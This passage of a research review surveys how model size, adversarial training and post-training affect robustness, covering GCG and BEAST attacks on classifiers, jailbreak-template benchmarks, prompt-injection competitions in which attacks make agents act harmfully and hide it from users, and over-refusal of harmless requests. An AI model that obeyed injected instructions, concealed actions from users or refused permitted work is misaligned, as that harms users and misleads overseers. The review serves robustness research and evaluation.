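so ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13 points. Ten times as much training data lowered it by about 3 points, but larger models also tend to have more data. When the researchers fitted both together, the effect of data fell to 0.5 points and the effect of size stayed at 12.5.

The trend is clear, but the formula is not accurate enough to forecast a particular model's ASR. For the 198-million-parameter Swin V2-L, it gives 30%, but the actual rate was 16.8%. The 36 models differ in design and training data as well as size, and the researchers didn't test the formula on models outside the fit. The formula also gives a negative ASR above about 35 billion parameters, a problem that log-odds avoid. More importantly, these attacks apply fixed or random changes without searching for each model's weak points, so the result is weak evidence about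 attackers who do search.

### Text classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, carried out the largest study of model size and robustness in text classifiers. They used ten models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each model's output layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels, then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of one task.

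The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models on each of the six tasks before any attack. Each figure is the lowest across repeated training runs.

| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
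| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The ASR covers only items that a model classified correctly before the attack, so these differences in accuracy don't distort it. Suppose one model has 99% accuracy and another has 61%, and an attack flips 10% of each model's correct answers. Their error rates under attack are about 11% and 45%, which makes the second model look four times as vulnerable, but both have an ASR of 10%.

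All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text, normally at the end. GCG, the strongest, uses the model's internals and ran for 2 or 10 iterations in the main comparison, depending on the task. BEAST doesn't need access to the internals. The third, a simple baseline, tries random tokens up to 1,280 times.

### Size without safety training

Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, size made no difference. On Spam, the attack success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million.

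Accuracy would not have predicted this. Even the smallest Spam classifier was 98% accurate, so accuracy had almost no room to improve, yet the ASR rose and fell considerably. On WordLength, accuracy rose by more than eight points but robustness didn't improve.

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes, and partly because of their huge training set, much of which larger models had generated.

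Chance also has a large effect on robustness. For *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from an earlier stage of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues trained classifiers from several versions of each Pythia model, saved during the last 3% of its original training. The versions were almost identical, but the resulting classifiers varied widely in robustness. Changing the saved version and the random seed together could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Their explanation is that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on clean text, only some of which also withstand attack.

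Robustness on Spam is about as hard to forecast as accuracy on the irregular benchmarks. In the 2024 experiments, Spam classifiers with more than 100 million parameters were markedly more robust than smaller ones, so a curve fitted to the small models would have forecast further improvement. In the 2025 results, robustness on Spam didn't keep improving.

### Attack compute is a better predictor than size

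The ASR was much more regular when Howe and colleagues plotted it against the compute spent on the attack. They modelled the log-odds of success as a straight line:

log10(p/(1 − p)) = a·log10(κ) + b

Here p is the ASR and κ is the attack compute as a fraction of the compute used to train the original model. The slope a measures how quickly the odds of success rise with attack compute. If a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, using 100 times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the ASR to about 9%.

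Larger models usually had a smaller slope, so extra effort gained the attacker less. However, size made little difference to the slope for GCG on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and larger models had steeper slopes for BEAST on Spam. The straight line describes how one model responds to more effort, but it doesn't show how to calculate a and b from a model's size, which a developer would need to forecast the robustness of an untrained model.

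### Adversarial training of text classifiers

Adversarial training made the effect of model size more consistent. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 training examples, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They strengthened the attack over the rounds because the classifiers became harder to fool. They trained Pythia models of all sizes and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters this way.

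On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, so greater robustness doesn't always reduce clean accuracy as it did in the image classifiers.

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. Processing one example takes about 1,500 times as much compute in the largest Pythia model as in the smallest, and the saving in examples was too small to offset this. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a later reanalysis of the Spam data, estimates that the compute needed grows as N^0.60. Needing fewer examples is still a big advantage if people have to write them.

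All model sizes improved at similar rates during training, so large models that started out more robust kept their lead without widening it. Even with these clearer trends, the 2024 study found no clean formula linking model size to attack success rate of the kind known for training loss, though it only covered models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

A developer doesn't know in advance which attacks a model will face, so it matters whether training against one attack protects against others. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. It protected them less well when the added tokens were moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Training didn't reliably protect any model when the added tokens came at the beginning,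 though the researchers ran this last test with only one random seed because it was expensive.

The evidence is less consistent on whether training against a weak attack protects a model from a strong one. In 2024, the researchers found that training on random tokens protected only the larger models against GCG. In 2025, it helped the small models more, with their attack success rate falling from above 95% to below 75%. The number of training rounds may explain some of the difference, since the smallest models had as many as 250 in 2025. A forecast of robustness against the attack used in training can't be assumed to hold for other attacks.

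### The offence-defence slope

Attackers and developers can both use more compute, so Howe and colleagues also examined which side benefits when both do. They plotted the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% ASR against the compute a developer uses for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes, with one line for each model size.

If a line has slope s, doubling the defence compute multiplies the attack compute needed for the same success rate by 2^s. With a slope of 1, the attacker also has to double their compute, so neither side gains. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much. After ten doublings at that slope, the developer uses about 1,000 times as much compute as at the start, and the attacker needs only 32 times as much.

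Every Pythia model had a slope below 1, so if the attacker and the developer both double their compute, the attack success rate rises. The developer fared even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The researchers still think that large models might eventually favour the defender, because the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left. An attacker therefore needs more compute against a given amount of defence. A developer who moves to a larger model starts from a better position, even though the slope of the new line is still below 1. If the lines kept shifting for long enough as models grew, attacking a model would take more compute than defending it.

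That is an extrapolation, and nobody has tested it on a held-out larger model. It also assumes that attackers will keep using similar methods, but a better attack could need less compute at every model size. More efficient adversarial training would help the defender, and the researchers point out that more efficient methods than theirs exist.

The two axes also measure different kinds of compute. The developer does adversarial training once, while the attacker uses compute on each input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who tries different inputs would need about 50 on average to get one success. A slope below 1 therefore means only that the defender's advantage shrinks as both sides use more compute, and attacks may still require a lot of it.

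### Whether the results apply to chatbots

A classifier with two possible answers is very different from a chatbot, but classifiers are important in their own right because companies use them to filter spam and to screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. The study also includes one test of chat models, in which the researchers used GCG on post-trained Qwen2.5 models to see if they would answer harmful requests they had previously refused. GPT-4o judged the replies. In this test, each larger model resisted the attack better than the one before.

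This seems to contradict the mixed results for Qwen2.5 classifiers, but the chat models had already received safety training. Howe and colleagues think the safety training explains the difference, because larger models also learned more from each example in adversarial training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing the same chat models with and without safety training.

The steady trend is also weaker evidence than the classifier results. It comes from a single family of models. The smaller models had refused fewer requests before the attack, so they were tested on fewer and perhaps easier requests during it. Qwen's developers haven't fully disclosed their post-training, so differences in safety training between the sizes could account for part of the trend.

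## Jailbreak resistance across sizes and releases of chat models

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether larger chat models are harder to jailbreak. Their results depend on which attacks they use and what they count as success, and they rarely have models that differ only in size.

### Two early results

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 paid workers to get harmful replies out of chatbots built by the AI company Anthropic. Attacking a model to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming. The chatbots had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, with four types at each size. The first was a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt, and the second had 14 examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 replies and showed workers only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The researchers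 trained the fourth to earn high ratings from that scoring model, a kind of post-training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The workers made 38,961 red-teaming attempts. All four types of chatbot started from the same language models. By the scoring model's ratings, the RLHF chatbots became harder to red-team as they grew, while size made no clear difference for the other three types.

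However, RLHF had trained the chatbots to earn high scores from the same kind of model that then graded them, so the larger ones may simply have been better at earning high scores. The workers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. These ratings were unreliable too. When three reviewers rated a sample of the same conversations, they and the workers agreed only moderately on which attacks had succeeded (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

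*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. It found no relation between model size and attack success rate within six model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families.

An attack counted as successful if the model clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if it did it badly. This keeps a model's ability out of its safety score. For copyright, however, an attack succeeded only if the model reproduced the protected text. The largest models had higher attack success rates on those tests, probably because the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text. A benchmark that counts only competent harmful answers could therefore rate larger models as less safe even if they refuse just as often.

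### Comparisons from 2026

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) compared twelve models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Parameters | ASR, plain | ASR, template | Rise in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.90 |
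| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.79 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 1.91 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 2.39 |
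| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 10.2 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | undisclosed | 1.8% | 9.4% | 7.6 | 1.73 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models resisted the templates much better. Pal didn't forecast any held-out models, but the published rates allow a crude check. In each family, a straight line through the two smaller models, plotting the log-odds of attack success against the logarithm of model size, gives a forecast for the largest. The line forecasts an attack success rate of 33% for the largest Qwen model, whose actual rate was 12.6%, and 22% for the largest Llama model, whose actual rate was 17.4%. Both forecasts are much closer than the middle model's rate, but the Qwen forecast is still 20 points too high.

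These models differed in more than size. Pal ran the small ones locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through hosting services, which may add their own filters. The settings for generating replies also differed, and the largest Llama model comes from an earlier generation than the two small ones.

The judge was also less reliable on the weaker models, agreeing less often with a human reviewer as attack success rose (a correlation of −0.96). Pal therefore subtracted every incoherent reply from each model's successes. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40% attack success, against 16% for the large ones. Judge error alone is unlikely to explain this gap, but the study can't show how much of it comes from size.

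Two models don't fit the trend. Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the attack success rate of the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B, though this lead shrinks if incoherent replies don't count. Mixtral did much worse than the 70-billion-parameter models. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, so it looks less unusual if only those count towards its size. However, DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it was among the most resistant.

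In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with an attack that adapts to each model's internals, and found that attack success did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It peaked at 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. A curve fitted only to models below such a peak would not predict the fall in attack success at larger sizes.

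This doesn't necessarily contradict Pal's steep decline for Qwen2.5. Pal tested nothing between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so would have missed a peak at 14 billion. The attacks also differed. Pal used the same templates for every model, while Wu and colleagues wrote their starting prompts with a model built from Qwen2.5-14B. Those prompts may have worked unusually well on Qwen2.5-14B itself, though that wouldn't explain the peak in Gemma.

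An adaptive attack can reverse the trend. Pal cites an experiment on models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger one. The success rate of GCG, the attack that Howe and colleagues used on classifiers, rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

### What seven models can establish

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. The larger models tended to be more resistant, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. A value of −1 would mean that every larger model was more resistant than every smaller one. If size and attack success were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time (p = 0.12).

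Seven models are too few to support the paper's conclusion that size does not predict robustness. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.95 to +0.25, which includes both a very strong benefit of size and a slight harm. With seven models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.79 would be statistically significant. If the true correlation were −0.64, a study would need about 17 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

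Seven models are enough to disprove a rule that larger models always resist jailbreaks better. Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 62.0%, twice the 30.8% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, and with 250 prompts each that difference is too large to be due to chance. A buyer therefore can't assume that the larger of two models is safer. But the seven models come from five developers and cover less than a fivefold range of size, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if one developer made its model ten times larger.

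The result also depends on what counts as a success. The correlation of −0.64 includes replies that the judge labelled only partly harmful, which were the great majority. If only fully harmful replies count, the published rates give a correlation of +0.32, so larger models look slightly worse. That figure is even less reliable, because it is based on very few replies (three of 250 for two models, and one of 250 for another).

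Changing the judge had a large effect on Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate. A simple judge that searched for standard refusal phrases gave it a rate of 40.8%, the highest of the seven models. The main judge, another language model, gave it 18.4%, the second lowest. The simple judge recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of this model's refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly ones. The main judge was Phi-4-14B, itself one of the seven models under test, and the researchers hadn't yet checked it properly against human judgements.

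### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose an attack multiplies a model's odds of failure by 10. A model that fails on 2% of plain requests will fail on 17% under attack, and a model that fails on 30% will fail on 81%. The first model's failure rate rises by 15 percentage points and the second's by 51, but the log-odds of failure rise by ln 10, or about 2.3, for both.

Pal's results also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The templates raised the attack success rate by 59.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7.6 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so they seem to have affected the small model almost eight times as much. In log-odds, the increases were 2.9 and 1.7, with the other ten models in between. The six smaller models averaged 2.3 and the six larger ones 2.0, but Pal calculated that even this difference would almost disappear if the judge missed 10% of harmful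 replies and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones.

Measured in percentage points, small models are much more vulnerable to the templates, but in log-odds the templates weaken every model by a roughly similar amount. Small models end up worse mainly because they already answered more of the plain requests. Percentages are the better guide when deciding whether to release a model, because they show how many harmful replies to expect. Log-odds are more useful for forecasting, because if the shift were constant, a developer could calculate a model's attack success rate from its harmful compliance rate on plain requests.

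The shift varies too much for an accurate forecast. For a model that fails on 2% of plain requests, shifts of 1.7 and 2.9 give attack success rates of 10% and 27%. The failure rate on plain requests is also uncertain. A rate of 1.8% is only about seven replies out of 400, and all seven could be mistakes if the judge wrongly flags more than 1.8% of safe replies.

### Small and large models in the MLCommons benchmark

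Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, most of them newer than Pal's, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons runs shared AI benchmarks. The researchers sent each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak methods, 11 of which count in the results. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. They call this difference the resilience gap, which here was 7.57 points.

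The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. Among the five large ones, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, so they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. The average across all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five large ones must have averaged about zero.

This is weaker evidence that size helps than it looks, because the groups are tiny and their averages depend on which models are in each. Gemma 4 31B is right at the boundary, and counting it as small would bring the small models' average gap below 16 points. The researchers also used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three small models, to help generate and choose their attacks, which may have made its gap larger.

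A negative gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. The model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, which might not help against a new one. It may have failed to understand the rewritten request and given a harmless reply by accident. Or the judge may have failed to understand the reply. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell which of these had happened.

On a set of replies that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it flagged safe replies that often across the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe responses 37.9% of the time, twice the average measured under attack. The labelled replies must therefore have been harder to judge than typical ones, so their error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

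An earlier version of the benchmark, v0.5, reported an average gap of 19.8 points in 2025. The average fell to 7.57 in v1.0, but MLCommons also changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions, so the drop doesn't show that models became safer. The small models in v1.0 had almost the same average gap as all the models in v0.5, so the lower average comes from the large models.

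### Successive releases

Developers often don't disclose the size of their leading models, but researchers can still check whether each release is harder to attack than the last. Franco (2026) compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. For each request, an attacking language model tried both a single persuasive rewording and a search that used the target's replies to improve the attack.

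The combined attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Extrapolating from the first two models would have predicted a further fall. Most of the increase came from persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The success rate of the search rose from 5.02% to 8.75%.

However, Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, with a newer attacking model. The five judge models and the requests stayed the same, but a better attacker could have caused some or all of the increase. To separate the attacker's effect from the difference between the two Fable models, Franco would have to run the newer attacker on Fable 5 as well.

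Wu and colleagues also found that a newer model was less resistant to their attack than an older one. After the attack had adapted to each model, it succeeded 71.6% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B and 57.8% of the time on the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

### Prompt injection in public competitions

AI agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, face a related attack called prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in the chat (direct injection) or in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection), and these instructions make the agent break its rules.

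*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect attacks worked 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

The organisers found only a limited correlation between robustness and model size or capability. For example, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o were similarly robust, although the organisers describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger. Such comparisons are weak evidence about size in general, because the developers of most of the 22 models haven't published the models' sizes.

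*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition that tested 13 newer models with 272,000 attempts. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the models, robustness was only weakly related to capability.

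The order was clearer within the Claude 4.5 family, where the success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. This fits the idea that scale helps when one developer trains all the models, but the comparison covers only three models, and Haiku ran with extended reasoning on while the other two didn't. Amazon's models showed a different pattern, with the newer Nova 2 Lite more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier.

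Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition. These worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because contestants had developed some of the attacks (at most 369) against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But even if all 369 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding them would only lower its rate to about 36%. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore more resistant to these attacks, though new ones written for it might work better.

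Gray Swan AI has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection. The organisers plan new scenarios for each round, which stops developers from training on old ones. As a result, the success rates of a model and its successor are directly comparable only if both take part in the same round.

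### Post-training as the explanation

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size for jailbreak resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection. Both relied mainly on comparisons between model families. Families also differ in their pretraining data and design, so these comparisons can't show that post-training is the cause.

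Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by adversarially training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against GCG. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 30.2% on the 13-billion-parameter version, so almost doubling the size of Llama 2 made little difference. A model of the same type and size as the Mistral model, but without this training, was weaker against every attack they tried. The protection was smaller against attacks that worked differently from GCG, so the experiment shows only that training can outweigh size for a particular attack.

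The effect of size may also depend on post-training. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models were harder to red-team only if they had been through RLHF, at least by the scoring model's ratings. If that result holds, size matters because larger models gain more from safety training. Howe and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers learned more from each attacked example is consistent with this. A comparison within one model family could then find an effect of size that a comparison of models with different safety training could easily miss.

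This explanation could account for Phi-3.5-mini's resistance and for the order of the three Claude models. It could explain the peaks that Wu and colleagues found within the Qwen and Gemma families only if the developers trained the sizes differently, which they may well have done. None of these studies tested the explanation properly, which would mean giving several sizes of one model the same safety training, attacking them all in the same way, and using the smaller ones to forecast the largest.

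## Refusing harmful requests, harmless requests and unanswerable questions

A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, but it would be useless. Its harmful compliance rate would be 0% and its over-refusal rate 100%. A refusal rate is therefore evidence of safety only when reported with how often the model refuses requests it should answer.

### Two kinds of error

A chart of refusal behaviour can show the over-refusal rate on the horizontal axis and the harmful compliance rate on the vertical axis. A perfect model would be in the bottom left corner, with no errors of either kind. A model that refused every request would be at the bottom right, and one that complied with every request would be at the top left. A model that refused 30% of requests at random would be at 30% on the horizontal axis and 70% on the vertical.

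Making a model more cautious means it answers fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth measure caution with c (lower means more cautious) and the ability to tell the requests apart with d′.

### An audit of 21 open models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 open models, using 7.1 million replies to four sets of prompts. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

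The table shows the Llama judge's results for five models on OR-Bench, which has 655 harmful prompts and about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. The last two columns give the results of applying Gupta and Tanwisuth's formulas to the published rates.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
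| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.3 |

The values of d′ and c are rough because safe answers to harmful prompts are counted as refusals, and because some values depend on very few unsafe answers (two out of 655 for Llama-3-8B).

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B make opposite mistakes. Given 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts like these, Llama-3-8B would refuse about 111 of the harmless ones and answer 3 of the harmful ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B would refuse 3 harmless ones and answer 297 harmful ones unsafely. Their d′ values are fairly close, so most of the difference comes from the threshold for refusing.

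Airavata, an Indian model, had 407 wrongful refusals and 117 unsafe answers, more of each than Llama-3-8B. It refuses a lot but is bad at telling which requests are harmful. Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both measures, so a model can keep one error rate low without raising the other.

Across the 21 models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its harmful compliance. But this result depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published rates is −0.40, which is weak evidence that more cautious models answer fewer harmful requests (p = 0.08).

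The correlation between the two error rates also depends on how the models differ. If they differed only in their threshold for refusing, the correlation would be negative, because more cautious models would refuse more harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones. It would be positive if they differed only in their ability to recognise harmful requests, because better models would make fewer errors of both kinds. A mixture of these differences can give a correlation near zero, even though every developer faces a trade-off when setting its model's threshold.

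### Model families and sizes

Al Hasan and Biswas found that, across generations and sizes, Llama models tended to refuse too much and Qwen models rarely did. Three generations of small Llama models refused between 6.62% and 17.08% of harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, while three generations of small Qwen models refused between 2.67% and 3.32%. With so few models, the difference between the families wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

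The largest Llama model, Llama-3.3-70B, doesn't fit the pattern. It refused only 1.99% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, a smaller share than any Qwen model in the audit. On OR-Bench, its error rates are much closer to an early Qwen model's than to Llama-3-8B's. Llama-3.3-70B was also the judge, so it graded its own replies.

The audit covers only two model families in more than one size of the same generation, and two or three sizes are too few to establish the shape of a trend. In the Qwen-2.5 family, over-refusal on OR-Bench was 0.80% at 7 billion parameters, 0.17% at 32 billion and 0.32% at 72 billion. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, harmful compliance fell from 29.71% at 7 billion parameters to 15.69% at 32 billion.

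One comparison supports the view that post-training matters more than size. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter model by further training the base version of Qwen-2.5-32B. The model therefore has the same size and original training as Qwen's own version, but it gave unsafe answers to 15.69% of the harmful prompts, while Qwen's version gave no unsafe answers.

### Dependence on the judge and the benchmark

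The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but not on harmful compliance (0.356). On ToxiGen, one judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11%, and the other gave it 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about replies that combined a warning with some help. One judge's harmful compliance scores account for only about 13% of the variation in the other's, so a trend fitted to one set of scores might not appear in the other.

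Al Hasan and Biswas report that a person reviewed 50 replies on which the two judges disagreed, to check which judge was more reliable. The reviewer reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 replies and the Qwen judge on 41. These figures can't be right. The judges' labels conflicted on every reply, so the reviewer could agree with only one judge each time, and the two numbers should add up to at most 50.

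Judges seem to agree more when the question is more concrete. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had a judge decide whether each reply did what the user requested. On a sample of 100 replies, a judge from another developer mostly gave the same labels (a kappa of 0.873). Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, but this doesn't measure how dangerous the replies were.

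The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of judge. Airavata refused 50.04% of harmless prompts on ToxiGen and 40.70% on OR-Bench, but only 1.56% on XSTest. DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate was 29.71% on OR-Bench and 0.22% on ToxiGen. A refusal rate forecast therefore applies only to the set of prompts it was made for.

### When the supplied text doesn't support an answer

Companies often give a chatbot documents and ask it to answer from them. If the documents contradict each other or leave out the relevant fact, the model should decline to answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering answerable questions and their source texts in 176 ways. Some changes were slight enough that the model should still answer. Others made a reliable answer impossible, for example by giving two different figures for a company's revenue.

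A refusal counted as correct only if the model also chose the right reason from six options, such as ambiguity or missing information. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on questions with a single source text, at 73.0%. On questions with several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, at 47.4%.

Muhamed and colleagues compared three model families on the single-text questions, and answer accuracy and refusal accuracy followed different paths as size increased:

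| Family | Sizes | Answer accuracy | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | peaked at 52.4% at 7 billion, then fell | rose steadily from 5.1% to 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | fell slightly | 3.1 times higher in the larger model |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | jumped from 13.0% to 56.1% between 4 and 7 billion | below 17% at every size |

Answer accuracy would have predicted refusal accuracy poorly. Beyond 7 billion parameters, the OLMo models got worse at answering but better at refusing. In the Qwen family, refusal accuracy did not rise above 17% despite a large jump in answer accuracy. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't improve this kind of refusal. That conclusion is too strong, because refusal accuracy improved in two of the three families.

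The training method also had a large effect. Some OLMo models had only learned to imitate example replies, while others had also learned from pairs of better and worse replies, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Adding DPO improved refusal accuracy at every model size. At 7 billion parameters the improvement was 3.4-fold, almost as large as the 3.8-fold improvement from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

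In this study, models that wrongly refused more questions tended to miss fewer of the refusals they should have made, with a correlation of −0.78 across models. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The audit found almost no correlation (−0.032). The difference could mean that the models in this study varied more in caution than in how well they recognised a flawed text.

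### Impossible programming tasks

Some requests have no correct answer. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests. Some were mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package that doesn't exist. In 54% of cases, the models wrote code that relied on something false or invented, and in 31% they refused. In most of the rest, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled package name.

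These low refusal rates don't reflect a reluctance to over-refuse. The models also received 91 solvable requests that closely resembled the impossible ones, and they wrongly refused only 1 time in 1,547. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a note explaining why each request was impossible and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of replies.

The table shows how often models of different sizes wrote such code.

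| Model size | Mathematically or logically impossible | Nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

The rank correlation with model size was −0.71 for the theoretical impossibilities (p = 0.002) and −0.47 for the invented names (p = 0.059). Larger models may recognise a well-known impossibility because their training data contain discussions of it, but those data contain no record that a plausible package name was never published.

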